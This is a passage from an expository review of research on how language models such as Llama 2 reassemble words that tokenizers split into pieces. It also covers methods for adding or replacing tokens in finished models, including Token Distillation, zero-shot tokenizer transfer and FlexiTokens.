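Models such as GPT-2 and Llama process text in a stack of layers. At each position, the model holds a hidden state, a vector that starts out as the learned vector of the token at that position. Each layer changes the hidden state in two steps. Attention brings in information from other positions, and then a feed-forward block transforms the hidden state at each position separately. Attention in these models uses only earlier positions, so the first piece of a split word never receives information about the pieces after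 it, and only the last piece's hidden state can come to represent the whole word.

### Telling words from scrambled pieces

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) began by testing whether the hidden states of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters, 32 layers) differ between real words and nonwords. They took 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits into two to four tokens. They made the nonwords by shuffling tokens among these words, keeping each token in a position where it normally occurs, so that "ing" remained an ending.

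Researchers trained a probe, a small program that tries to predict a property of the input from hidden states alone. If a probe succeeds, the hidden states must contain information about that property. This probe classified each hidden state by the four most similar examples in its training data. When given the hidden state of a word's last token, it was close to chance in the first layers and reached 89% accuracy at layer 13.

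A model could separate the two groups without recognising any words, just by registering which tokens often follow each other. The researchers therefore repeated the test on the second-to-last token of words with three or more tokens. The tokens up to that point occur together at least as often as the whole word does, so a probe that relied on familiar sequences should still have worked. Instead, the probe's accuracy fell 28 points to 61%. A three-token word has one pair of neighbouring tokens at that point and two at the end, but this difference seems too small to explain the drop.

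The real words that the probe misclassified as gibberish were often rare and complex, such as "Unitarianism". It also misclassified "nonwith" and "quadruropic" as real words, and their parts look like parts of real words.

### Finding the whole word in its last piece

If detokenization works as described, the hidden state at a word's last piece should come to resemble the vector of the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues tested this on words that have their own token, because those words have a vector to compare with. They took single-token words of more than three letters from Wikipedia text and split each at random into two to five tokens, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". After each layer, they checked whether the original word's vector was the one in the vocabulary closest to the hidden state at the last piece.

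The right vector was often the closest from about layer 8, and the success rate peaked at more than 80% around layer 15. The rate then declined, possibly because later layers focus on predicting the next token. For 93.2% of the words, the right vector was the closest after at least one layer.

Models can also rebuild some misspelled words. A typing error makes the tokenizer split a word in unusual ways, as when "develoment" becomes de, vel, oment. In the best layer, the last piece's vector was closest to that of the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time, and this happened in at least one layer for 66% of the words.

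Kaplan and colleagues conclude that models have an inner lexicon, a store of words they recognise that is larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. The test on artificially split words can't show that the store is larger, because every word tested was in the vocabulary. The evidence for that comes from a different test, on words the tokenizer actually splits.

### The same word cut two ways

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, measured how well individual splits work. They also started from single-token words (8,933 for Llama 2) and ran each through the model once as a single token and once in pieces. Their score, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the two hidden states after layer 30, near the end of the model. A score close to 1 means the model has rebuilt the word from its pieces.

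The score also predicts how likely a cut is to change the model's next-token prediction. The researchers ranked all two-token cuts by score and compared the model's most likely next token after the cut word with its most likely next token after the whole word. The two matched in 78% of cases in the top fifth and 24% in the bottom fifth.

The main example is "advanced". When Llama 2 reads ad + vanced, its predictions are almost the same as after the single token, and include "technology". When it reads advance + d, it predicts "raft" and "iet", which would make "draft" and "diet". The model seems to treat the d as the start of a new word typed without a space before it. Four more examples show how much the choice of split can matter.

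| Word | Better cut | Score | Worse cut | Score | Likeliest next token after the worse cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | sh + own | 0.96 | show + n | 0.29 | ights |
| median | med + ian | 0.92 | media + n | 0.26 | ation |
| gender | g + ender | 0.98 | ge + nder | 0.36 | 8 |
| cried | c + ried | 0.92 | cr + ied | 0.29 | ie |

After show + n, the model is apparently on its way to "nights", and after media + n to "nation".

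This design avoids two of the complications in the earlier experiments. Each comparison cuts the same word in two ways, so differences in word frequency can't explain the result, and both cuts produce two tokens. The tokenizer would leave the word whole, so neither cut is its usual segmentation.

### Why a morpheme boundary didn't help

Advance + d is roughly the cut a linguist would choose. It keeps the stem whole and separates the past-tense ending, although the e of "-ed" has merged with the e of the stem. Ad + vanced breaks the stem after two letters. Show + n, another cut on a morpheme boundary, also fails, and err + or, which keeps the related verb "err" whole, scores only 0.48. None of the better cuts in the table falls on a morpheme boundary.

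So cutting a common word at a morpheme boundary doesn't ensure that a model will recognise it. In these examples, the problem is probably the last piece. The last position has to represent the whole word, and a lone d or n starts from a vector shared by thousands of different words. "Advance" is also complete without the d, so the model has little basis for predicting an ending. The piece vanced, on the other hand, rarely appears outside "advanced" and almost identifies the word by itself. That can't be the full explanation, though, because sh + own works very well even though own is an ordinary English word.

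The table doesn't show that morpheme cuts are generally worse. Busigin and Pinter chose its four words from those with the largest gap between their best and worst cuts, and they don't compare morpheme cuts with other cuts across all the words. Kaplan and colleagues provide a partial comparison by splitting single-token words before the endings "ing", "ion" and "est", as in eat + ing. Llama 2 recovered 85% of the words. These cuts also fall on morpheme boundaries, but the last piece is a familiar ending longer than one letter.

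"Advanced" is also a poor test of the main argument for morpheme cuts, which concerns rare words such as "overseasoned". The model has a stored meaning for "advanced" and only has to recognise the word. Morpheme cuts helped in BERT, but BERT's attention reaches forwards as well as backwards, unlike Llama 2's. BERT therefore doesn't depend on the last piece to gather information from the others.

The examples add to the doubts about morphological alignment as a measure of good segmentation, since advance + d would get a perfect alignment score, yet Llama 2 misreads it.

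### Attention first, then the feed-forward block

A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests whether the model uses it. Researchers run a model on two inputs, copy one internal value from the first run into the second, and see how the second run's output changes.

Busigin and Pinter applied this to pairs of split words that share one piece. In each pair, one word has a high score and the other a low score, at least 0.30 apart.

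- In 6,409 pairs, the last piece is the same. For example, po + or scores 0.91 and err + or scores 0.48. The hidden state at "or" starts out the same in both words, so the difference must come from the first piece, and only attention can bring that in.
- In 6,254 pairs, the first piece is the same. For example, fo + lder scores 0.94 and fo + od scores 0.51. Attention has almost the same information to bring over from "fo", so the difference should come from what the feed-forward block does with the second piece.

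For pairs that share a last piece, the researchers copied the attention output at that piece from one run into the other, for example at "or" from the po + or run into the err + or run. They then measured how similar the final hidden state was to that of the whole word, in this case "poor". Across all such pairs, this similarity was about 0.43 without copying and about 0.95 when the model actually received the right pieces. Copying only the attention output of layer 1, a single vector, closed 53% of that gap, more than any other single component at any layer. (The paper numbers layers from 0, so layer 1 is the second layer.)

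Attention also carries information between ordinary words, so the effect might have been unrelated to rebuilding words. As a control, the researchers made the same change with pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". The change closed 6% of the gap for ordinary words and 51% for split words, on a measure that works for both.

For the pairs that share a first piece, the result was the opposite. Copying the attention output of layer 1 closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the output of the feed-forward block closed 53%.

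Together, the two sets of pairs support a two-stage mechanism, in which attention carries a signal from the first piece to the last and the feed-forward block combines it with the last piece to form the word. Most of the signal comes from three of the layer's attention heads, which are units that work in parallel. Their output has an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the whole word's vector. It varies with the first piece, so it isn't a general signal that a word is complete.

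The attention copy also raised the share of cases in which the model's most likely next token was the same as after the whole word, from 3.5% to 27.6%. Copying from an unrelated word gave 3.9%. Successful splits reached 60.4%, so the attention output of layer 1 accounts for much, but not all, of the process.

### Retrieving a word or composing one

Kaplan and colleagues had already described a process with the same two stages, based on where attention goes and on what the feed-forward blocks add. In 5,571 two-token words, the last piece attended to the first much more strongly in layers 1 and 2 than a single-token word attends to the word before it. In most later layers, its attention to the first piece was weaker than this single-token baseline.

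To test whether the feed-forward blocks matter, they returned to splits such as eat + ing. They set the feed-forward block's output to zero in the layers where it resembled the whole word's vector, about 5% of all layers. The rate at which the word could be recovered fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of outputs at random had little effect. This result is partly built into the method, because removing outputs that look like "eating" should make the hidden state look less like "eating".

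A second experiment avoids that problem by testing whether the model can retrieve facts about the word. The researchers asked Llama 2 for the capitals of countries whose names are single tokens. It answered 95% correctly when the names were whole and 88% when they were split in two. Removing feed-forward outputs at random lowered accuracy on the split names to 74%, and removing the ones that resembled the country's name lowered it to 41%. The model lost access to a fact about the country, and access to such facts is closer to what we mean by understanding a word.

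Kaplan and colleagues think the feed-forward block retrieves a stored word, while Busigin and Pinter think it composes the word. When Busigin and Pinter scaled the output of the layer 1 block from zero to its normal strength, the score rose smoothly, which they say rules out a discrete lookup. But they scaled the output after the block had produced it. If the block had looked up a stored vector for "folder", adding half of that vector would presumably also have moved the model partway towards "folder", so the smooth curve is compatible with both accounts. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because Kaplan and colleagues describe their lexicon as "soft", meaning that a word can come from several vectors and several layers.

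The two studies' findings about layers are compatible. Kaplan and colleagues measured when the whole word becomes readable in the hidden state, which was mostly several layers after layer 1, while Busigin and Pinter measured when the information needed to build the word arrives.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found signs of the attention stage without running any text through a model. They used the weights of GPT-2's first layer to calculate how strongly each token would attend to every token in the 50,257-token vocabulary. In two of that layer's heads, the token "iens" attends most strongly to "sap", forming "sapiens". In one of those heads, "Al" comes second, forming "Aliens".

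The split "Al" + "iens" ignores the boundary between "alien" and "-s", but the model has still learned to connect the two pieces. The attention head that connects them also links "Jackson" to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", so it has learned which tokens often appear together, whether or not they form a word. Kamoda and colleagues also found that the first layer favours nearby tokens, which helps attention find the right "Al". Their analysis covers one layer of a small model from 2019 and shows which pieces attention connects but not how the model interprets them.

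### Longer words and other models

Words split into more pieces take more layers to rebuild, but not many more. Busigin and Pinter copied the entire hidden state at the last piece from a successful run into a failed one, layer by layer, and recorded the layer at which this closed 80% of the gap between the two runs. In Llama 2, that was layer 2 for words split into two pieces and layer 6 for words split into six.

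The middle pieces of a word pass information along. In pairs such as ant + ic + ipa + tion and part + ic + ipa + tion, only the first piece differs. Replacing the hidden states of all the middle pieces at layer 2 with those from the other word lowered the score at the last piece by 9% for three-piece words and by 21% for five-piece words. The score would not have dropped if the middle pieces took no part.

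They also repeated the main experiments on eleven other models with 410 million to 7.1 billion parameters. All of them showed the two stages, but at different depths. These are the layers at which six of the models reached the 80% mark.

| Model | How it encodes position | Layers in the model | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
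| Llama 2 (7 billion) | rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 (2.6 billion) | rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| OPT (6.7 billion) | learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

The second column describes how a model keeps track of word order. Rotary encoding and ALiBi make attention depend directly on the distance between two tokens. With learned encoding, each position has its own vector, and the model has to work out distances from those. All six models with rotary encoding rebuilt two-piece words by layer 3, while the five with learned encoding took until layers 5 to 10. The two groups don't differ consistently in size, training text or tokenizer. Busigin and Pinter suggest, but haven't tested, that attention can find "the token just before this one" in a single step when distance is available directly.

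Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, found another kind of difference. They took 3,432 English words that have their own token but can also be split into two, such as li + mit. They ran each piece through a model separately, added the two hidden states and applied a rotation fitted on other words. They then checked whether the whole word with the closest hidden state was the original word.

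In Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, adding the pieces' vectors worked well in all layers. In Falcon and Qwen 2.5, it worked in the early layers and then declined. In Llama 3 and 3.1, it worked moderately well for the initial vectors and hardly at all afterwards. When the researchers ran both pieces together, so that attention could connect them, the Llama models did well in their middle layers. This fits the two-stage account, because these models build the word only after the last piece has received information about the first.

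In all six models, words with internal structure, such as "prepared", "intensive" and "hotpot", were closer to the sum of their pieces than simple words such as "dog" were. Peng and colleagues had predicted this, since the meaning of a simple word doesn't come from its parts. But they chose at random among all the possible two-token cuts, so "numeric" could be n + umeric as well as numer + ic. The result therefore reflects a difference between kinds of words, and doesn't show whether cutting them in the right place helps.

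### Predicting a failure from layer 2

If the early layers determine whether a model rebuilds a word from its pieces, a failure should be detectable there, long before the model writes anything. Busigin and Pinter treated the highest-scoring fifth of splits as successes and the lowest-scoring fifth as failures. They subtracted the average early hidden state of the failures from that of the successes, which gives a direction in the model's internal space. Their probe scores a new split by how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

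The measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. At layer 2 of Llama 2, the probe reached 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. A probe trained only on isolated words still reached 0.91 on new words in sentences. Across all twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

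These numbers overstate how well the probe would do on all splits, because the researchers left out the middle 60%, where success and failure are hardest to tell apart. Even so, this simple measurement at layer 2 predicts a surprising amount about the model's state at layer 30. Busigin and Pinter suggest using the measurement to flag misread words before a model finishes its answer. They also propose judging tokenizers by a model's early hidden states instead of its answers, because the answers also depend on the quality of the model.

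### Words from single characters

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, asked whether models that receive text one character at a time work with the characters directly or rebuild the usual tokens first. After each layer, they listed the five vocabulary entries closest to the hidden state at every character. They measured the share of the text's standard tokens that appeared anywhere in those lists. The table gives the highest share in any layer for ARC-Easy, the set of school science questions.

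| Model | Accuracy, standard tokens | Change with single characters | Standard tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

Across the four question sets, the models recovered between 51% and 97% of the tokens. Longer tokens were harder to recover. Qwen recovered 86% of the two-letter tokens but only 39% of those with five or more letters.

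Yang and colleagues then removed the recovered words by subtracting, at each character, the part of the hidden state that points in the direction of the token the character belongs to. Accuracy dropped substantially when they did this from an early layer onwards but hardly changed when they started at a late layer. The models therefore use the rebuilt words early on. This also helps to explain the poor accuracy of Llama 3.2, which recovers only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the rest too late to help.

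To test how characters are combined, the researchers blocked attention among the characters of the same token in the first five layers. All three models then recovered fewer words. The block, as the paper defines it, also stops each character from attending to itself, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with combining characters. Still, the result agrees with the other studies that early attention gathers the pieces of a word.

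The conclusion that robustness doesn't come from working with characters directly is harder to accept for Qwen, because it recovered the smallest share of tokens but lost the least accuracy. Perhaps the questions can be answered from about half of their words, or Qwen represents the other words in a form that this method doesn't detect. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, though, the larger models recovered more words in their early layers and lost less accuracy on ARC-Easy. The 1.5-billion, 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions lost 24.5, 6.7 and 2.3 points.

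### Words without a token of their own

Nearly all of this evidence comes from words that have their own token, which the researchers split on purpose so that the single token could serve as a reference for comparison. These are common words that the model processed as whole tokens many thousands of times in training. "Overseasoned" has no single-token form, so canonicity can't be calculated for it. The failure probe could be run on it, but the result couldn't be checked by the same method. Busigin and Pinter say that detokenization probably matters most for rare words, technical terms and names, and that their method can't show whether the same mechanism applies to those words.

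Kaplan and colleagues also tested real split words by taking the hidden state at a word's last piece and inserting it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word twice. The model had to write out the word's tokens from that one vector. Llama 2 did this for up to 64% of the words with vectors from layers 5 to 7, and for 77.4% when success at any layer counted. This is the best evidence that the inner lexicon goes beyond the vocabulary, because the model had never received such vectors as input in training. Llama 3 and Yi, another open model, recovered a larger share.

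Llama 2 may still represent the meaning of some of the 22.6% of split words that fail this test. The test requires the exact spelling, and a hidden state could contain the idea of too much salt without enough detail to spell "overseasoned". The test also uses only the last position, but the model may keep a word's meaning spread over several, since later tokens can attend to all the pieces. Passing the test doesn't prove that the model represents a word's meaning, because a model can repeat a word correctly without doing so.

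The figure suggests that for about a fifth of its split words, Llama 2 has no whole-word form ready at the last piece. These are probably the rarer words on the whole. Kaplan and colleagues don't break the failures down by frequency, but the real words that the probe rejected in the scrambled-pieces experiment were often rare. For such words, a split in the wrong place could do lasting damage.

Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, used a similar repetition test to follow real split words through the layers of Qwen3, a 30-billion-parameter model. The tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into L, ay, la. With the test, they could recover "Lay" at the second piece after layer 1 and "Layla" at the third piece after layer 5. They found this step-by-step merging from the left in several languages, including English and Gujarati.

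The intermediate strings depend on where the tokenizer cuts the word. "Lay" is unrelated to the name "Layla", but this does no harm because the model has learned the name and eventually rebuilds it. If a model merges BERT's pieces of "undesirable" in the same way, it would first combine und and es into "undes", and the stem would appear only after the last piece is added. That is probably good enough for such a common word. With a rare word such as "overseasoned", the first piece, overseas, is already a complete word with the wrong meaning, and the model may have no stored whole word to correct it.

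## Changing the vocabulary of a finished model

A model would never have to put overseas and oned together if "overseasoned" had a token of its own. Adding a token to a finished model is easy in itself, because the new string just goes on the vocabulary list and gets the next free number. The hard part is finding a vector for it. Training shaped the vectors of the old tokens, and the new token has none. It usually needs two: an input vector, which the model starts from when it reads the token, and an output vector, which it uses to calculate how probable the token is as the next one. (Some models use the same vector for both.)

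According to *Beyond Initialization Loss* (2026), Hugging Face's standard software library draws each new word's vector from around the average of all existing vectors. This vector contains nothing about the word, so the model has to learn everything about it in further training. Many developers instead average only the vectors of the word's old pieces. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes doing this to enlarge a finished model's vocabulary from about 65,000 entries to about 125,000, and calls the average only "a sensible starting point" for the training that followed.

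Averaging the pieces' vectors ignores their order, so "houseboat" and "boathouse" would get the same vector if a tokenizer cut both into "house" and "boat". It also skips the model's layers, where most of the combining of pieces into a word happens.

### How much of a word's meaning an average keeps

Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025), in *Token Distillation*, give the example of "palatable", which a tokenizer may split into "pal", "at" and "able", none of which has anything to do with taste. To measure the harm from such splits, they gave medical words their own tokens in eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each model to define the words, had a larger model judge the definitions, and ran standard medical benchmarks. The table shows averages over the eight models.

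| Source of the new vector | Medical benchmarks | Correct definitions |
|---|---|---|
| None (the word stays split) | 66.5% | 95.8% |
| Random numbers | 57.5% | 0.1% |
| Average of the old pieces | 60.8% | 18.6% |
| Training on next-token prediction | 63.0% | 59.4% |
| Token Distillation | 64.6% | 74.4% |
| Token Distillation plus next-token prediction | 64.7% | 83.3% |

With averaged vectors, the models could define fewer than one word in five, but their benchmark scores barely reflect this. Even random vectors, which carry no information, lowered scores by only nine points, presumably because many questions can be answered from the other words. Most studies of vocabulary changes report only benchmark scores, so a small drop in their results doesn't mean that the model still understands the new tokens.

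Token Distillation trains a new token's vector to reproduce the effect of the word's original tokens. Dobler and colleagues collect up to 25 short passages that contain the word, run the model on each with the word split as usual, and record the hidden states at the positions after the word. Then they replace the split word with the new token and adjust only its vector to bring the hidden states at those later positions as close as possible to the recorded ones. One GPU handles 2,500 new tokens in under ten minutes. Matching the hidden states after layer 4 already gives good results, which fits the evidence that models combine the pieces of a word in their early layers.

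The method failed on one model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which defined none of the words correctly. This model uses the same vector for a token's input and output, and the method made that vector so long that the model kept writing the token. Adding some ordinary next-token training prevented this, which explains much of the difference between the last two rows.

This method trains the new token to match the model's reading of the split word. If the model takes "overseasoned" to be related to "overseas", the new token will reproduce that mistake. The medical words couldn't reveal this problem, because the models already defined 95.8% of them correctly when they were split. The experiment therefore shows how much understanding a new token preserves, but it doesn't test whether a token can improve the understanding of a word that the model misreads.

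### Using the vector the model already builds

When a word is split, Llama 2 builds a hidden state for the whole word at its last piece. Kaplan and colleagues use this state as the new vector, taking it from the earliest layer at which it passes their repetition test.

That hidden state can't go straight into the vocabulary, because hidden states and vocabulary vectors are organised differently. The researchers therefore run all the existing single-token words through the model and fit one rotation that maps their hidden states at that layer to their input vectors, and another that maps them to their output vectors. They apply both rotations to the new word's hidden state. Finally, they freeze the rest of the model and train one correction for all new input vectors and another for all new output vectors. This takes up to 30 minutes on one GPU, so their description of the method as "finetuning-free"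 is slightly inaccurate. But the corrections are shared, so anything specific to one word comes from its hidden state.

They tested Llama 2 on predicting the next token in three kinds of text. For an added word, they counted a prediction as correct if the model chose either the new token or the first of the word's old pieces.

| Text | Added words: original model | Averaged pieces | Hidden state | All words: original model | Averaged pieces | Hidden state |
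|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 32.2% | 17.8% | 28.4% | 52.2% | 47.3% | 51.9% |
| Medical abstracts | 28.0% | 17.1% | 25.9% | 51.7% | 47.9% | 51.1% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 41.3% | 11.9% | 41.4% | 53.5% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the texts became 10.5% to 14.5% shorter in tokens. This reduction is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose which words to add by how often they occurred in the test text. When the model got an added word right in Arabic, it almost always used the new token. In English, it still started to spell out the word with the old pieces in about two fifths of those cases.

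Kaplan and colleagues didn't test whether the model understood the added words better, and the method gives little reason to expect that it did. Words that fail the repetition test at every layer get no token, and these are probably the rarer words, which bad splitting is most likely to harm.

Mehta and colleagues tried the method in 14 languages, mainly on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. In most languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, it beat the other ways of setting the vectors, in several cases by about 20 points. In Latin-alphabet languages, averaging the vectors of the pieces worked best. The method did poorly in languages that the model doesn't officially support, such as Amharic, probably because the model's hidden states for them are already weak.

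They also extended the method, under the name FragMend, to parts of words. With only 1,000 training texts, it adds two to three times as many entries as using whole words alone. The extra entries matter most for languages such as Odia, which needs about ten times as many tokens as English for the same content. A part can occur in several words, as "the" does in "they" and "either", so it has several candidate hidden states, and FragMend uses the one from the earliest successful layer. Very short parts made results worse, and leaving out those of fewer than three characters raised Qwen3's reading comprehension score in Gujarati from 55.0 to 68.2. The average did well in the Latin alphabet, but the tests covered reading comprehension, topic classification and text prediction, so they may again have missed a loss in the understanding of single words.

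### Continuing the tokenizer's training

Someone who adapts a model to a new language also has to decide which tokens to add. The common approach is to train a new tokenizer on that language and add the tokens that the old vocabulary lacks. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (Purason, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) found that many tokens added this way are useless. A BPE tokenizer applies its merges in a fixed order, so if it already splits "information" into "inform" and "ation", it will never produce the newly added "infor" and "mation".

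An alternative to the common approach is to resume BPE training where it stopped, using new text that the existing tokenizer has already split into tokens. In experiments that added 32,000 tokens to the tokenizer of Qwen 2.5 this way, 7% of the new tokens, averaged over 70 languages, never occurred in 10,000 test documents, compared with 21% for the common approach.

Researchers adapted two small Llama 3.2 models to Estonian by replacing 16,000 tokens that are rare in Estonian and English with 16,000 Estonian ones. They started each new token's vector as the average of the vectors for the pieces the old tokenizer split it into. The average Estonian token grew from 2.6 to 4.5 bytes. Further training on the same mixture of Estonian and English text took 26% less time than with the old tokenizer.

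The new tokenizer didn't improve accuracy. The 1-billion-parameter model did about equally well with either tokenizer. The 3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with the new one at translating into Estonian, and its Estonian reading comprehension score fell from 52.9% to 48.7%, though the margins of error overlap. Purason and colleagues measured no effect on rare or derived words.

Continued training adds new merges at the end of the list, so the tokenizer still applies all the old ones first. The added merges can therefore remove a cut within a word but can't move it. If a tokenizer cuts "overseasoned" into "overseas" and "oned", it could learn to join the two, given enough examples, but it could not learn to cut the word into "over" and "seasoned".

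### Replacing the whole tokenizer

A new tokenizer would have no such legacy, but it needs tens of thousands of vectors at once. Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić (2024), in *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer*, trained a second, smaller network to predict them. For each new token, the network takes the vectors of the old pieces that spell it, in order, and returns an input vector and an output vector.

The researchers trained the second network on a series of made-up tokenizers. To make each one, they collected the letter strings in a pool of texts, scored each string by its frequency plus random noise, and took the highest-scoring strings as the vocabulary. The second network predicted vectors for that vocabulary, the frozen language model processed text using them, and the researchers adjusted the second network to reduce the language model's prediction errors. After 200,000 steps, the second network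 could handle tokenizers it had not been trained on.

When a newer method moved Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters, to GPT-2's tokenizer, the model's average on five English benchmarks fell from 76.9% to 73.0%. The best earlier method that needed no training, a weighted average of existing vectors, left it at 55.6%. Further training on 800 million tokens brought the newer method's result up to 74.9%. Losses were larger on non-English text. With tokenizers made for German, Spanish, French, Italian and Russian, the texts of a general knowledge test took 30% to 47% fewer tokens, but accuracy fell by 8 to 15 points.

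Minixhofer and colleagues tested their method on benchmarks, code and sequence length, but not on single words. Dobler and colleagues later included it in their definition test, using the three models that had a trained network. The models defined 69%, 74% and 80% of the medical words correctly, far more than with averaged pieces and somewhat fewer than with Token Distillation. So a network can learn meaning from a word's pieces that averaging them doesn't capture. For new tokens that stood for several words, such as "spill the beans", the share was only 15% to 28%.

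The second network takes a lot of compute to train but very little to use. The one for Mistral has 678 million parameters, about 9% as many as Mistral itself. Each new base model needs its own network, but fine-tuned versions of that model can share it.

More recent work has tried to use less computation. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) gave a Llama 3.2 model the tokenizer of Qwen 2 by training it to reproduce the original model's predictions. The retrained model scored close to the original on tests of physical common sense, general knowledge and yes-or-no questions. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) replaced the 151,000 vocabulary entries of three Qwen3 models with 49,000 chosen for Portuguese, without any training. This removed about 68% of the parameters that store the vocabulary but lowered scores on the easier benchmarks.

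### Models that learn where to cut

All these methods still cut text by a fixed list. *FLEXITOKENS* (Owodunni, Ahia and Kumar, 2026) removes the list. Its model reads single bytes, and a small module estimates how likely a boundary is after each byte. The bytes between two boundaries become one piece, the main part of the model processes the pieces, and a final module turns the results into byte predictions. The boundary module trains along with the rest of the model, so fine-tuning on a new kind of text can change where it cuts.

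Left alone, such a module tends to put a boundary after every byte. Earlier models prevented this with a penalty that pulled the number of boundaries toward a fixed rate, which made the cuts almost as rigid as a tokenizer's. Owodunni and colleagues allow a range instead. For a text of N bytes with k boundaries, the penalty is

max(k/N − α, 0) + max(β − k/N, 0)

which is zero as long as k/N lies between β and α. For English they set α to one third, so pieces can average three bytes or more without penalty, up to a limit set by β.

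This does not repair a finished model. The models, with 126 million and 388 million parameters, were trained from scratch on 56 billion bytes of text in six languages. They were then fine-tuned on various tasks, including sorting medical abstracts and judging whether one Urdu sentence follows from another. The original training data contained no text in Urdu's script. These accuracies are for the smaller models.

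| How the model cuts text | Medical abstracts | Urdu sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BPE tokenizer | 57.7% | 54.1% |
| After a fixed number of bytes | 60.2% | 57.1% |
| Learned cuts, fixed rate | 62.8% | 54.8% |
| FlexiTokens | 63.2% | 57.3% |

FlexiTokens beat BPE by 5.5 points on the medical abstracts, but learned cuts at a fixed rate had already gained 5.1. On Urdu, FlexiTokens did no better than a model that cuts after a set number of bytes, regardless of where words begin and end, so sensible word boundaries can't explain that gain. The BPE model also had only 5 layers, against 16 for the small FlexiTokens model, because the researchers kept the total number of parameters equal and BPE's 50,000 vocabulary vectors used up most of them.

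Owodunni and colleagues argue that the cuts adapt to medicine, and they show a passage in which the model keeps medical terms whole where BPE breaks them up. The averages don't show this adaptation, since medical abstracts came out at about 3.2 bytes per piece, roughly the same as the 3.3 for general English in the larger model. The researchers didn't ask the models what any medical term means, and a classifier can usually sort an abstract without understanding its rarest word.

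In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted a finished model to work on bytes. They kept the main layers of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained new modules around them to build pieces from bytes. The final stage of training used 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number typically used in pretraining. Bolmo came close to Olmo 3 on most benchmarks and did much better on questions about the letters in words.

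The converted model's boundary module can look one byte ahead, which lets it cut "flowerbed" after "flower" without also cutting "flowers" there. But the researchers trained it to copy the cuts of Olmo's old tokenizer, and it soon did so with more than 99% accuracy, so a misplaced cut survives the conversion. The conversion does change how the model makes a vector for each piece. It now builds the vector from the bytes, so two pieces with similar spelling may get more similar vectors than before. Whether this helps with rare derived words is unknown.

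### New tokens or new cuts

Splitting the input differently, with a hyphen or FLOTA, needs no new vectors or training, and it works immediately on newly coined words if the vocabulary contains their parts. A new token can help only with words chosen in advance, and rare words often have too few examples to learn a vector from. Many of the derived words in the DagoBERT study's Reddit collection occurred only once. When real example passages are lacking, Dobler and colleagues' method can have the model write its own, which worked nearly as well for medical words. But if the model has learned the wrong meaning of a word, its examples will use the word wrongly too.

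New tokens also make the model larger. Each token in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 needs two vectors of 4,096 numbers, so giving a token to each of the 413,271 derived words in that collection would add about 3.4 billion parameters, nearly half the size of the model. In small models, the vocabulary already accounts for most of the parameters. Purason and colleagues point out that in the smallest Gemma 3, it takes up 170 million of 270 million.

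Adding a new token shortens the text, and methods such as Token Distillation fit the token's vector to the model's existing layers. FLOTA, by contrast, gave BERT splits it had not been trained on. A new token is probably the better choice for a common technical term that a tokenizer splits into five pieces. For rare derived words, changing how words are split covers many more cases.

Many vocabularies have separate entries for "walk", "walked", "walking" and "Walk". In *Vocab Diet*, Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025) found that adding a fixed offset to a base word's vector gives a usable vector for many of its variants, so "walked" can be represented as "walk" plus a past-tense offset. The same offset works for many words, which frees room in the vocabulary for others. Inflections are the easy case because "-ed" changes the meaning of nearly every verb in the same way. An offset for "over-"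 would work for "overseasoned" and "overpaid" but not for "overlook", which doesn't mean to look too much.

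## Training models with different tokenizers, and comparing languages

Every repair so far starts from a model trained with the original tokenizer. If splitting words at morpheme boundaries helps, a model trained on those splits from the start should do even better. Researchers can test this by training the same model several times, each time with a different tokenizer.

*Byte Pair Encoding is Suboptimal for Language Model Pretraining* (Bostrom and Durrett, 2020) started this line of work. For both English and Japanese, Bostrom and Durrett trained BERT-type models that differed only in their tokenizer, either byte-pair encoding (BPE) or Unigram, and fine-tuned them on the same tasks. Unigram's splits followed morphology more closely, and its models matched or beat the BPE models. Bostrom and Durrett hoped that developers would switch, but van der Goot's count showed that recent text-generating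 models still use BPE.

However, changing the algorithm changes the vocabulary and the number of tokens per word as well as where words are split. A better result for Unigram would therefore not by itself show that alignment caused the improvement.

### Telugu: the algorithm mattered more than the alignment

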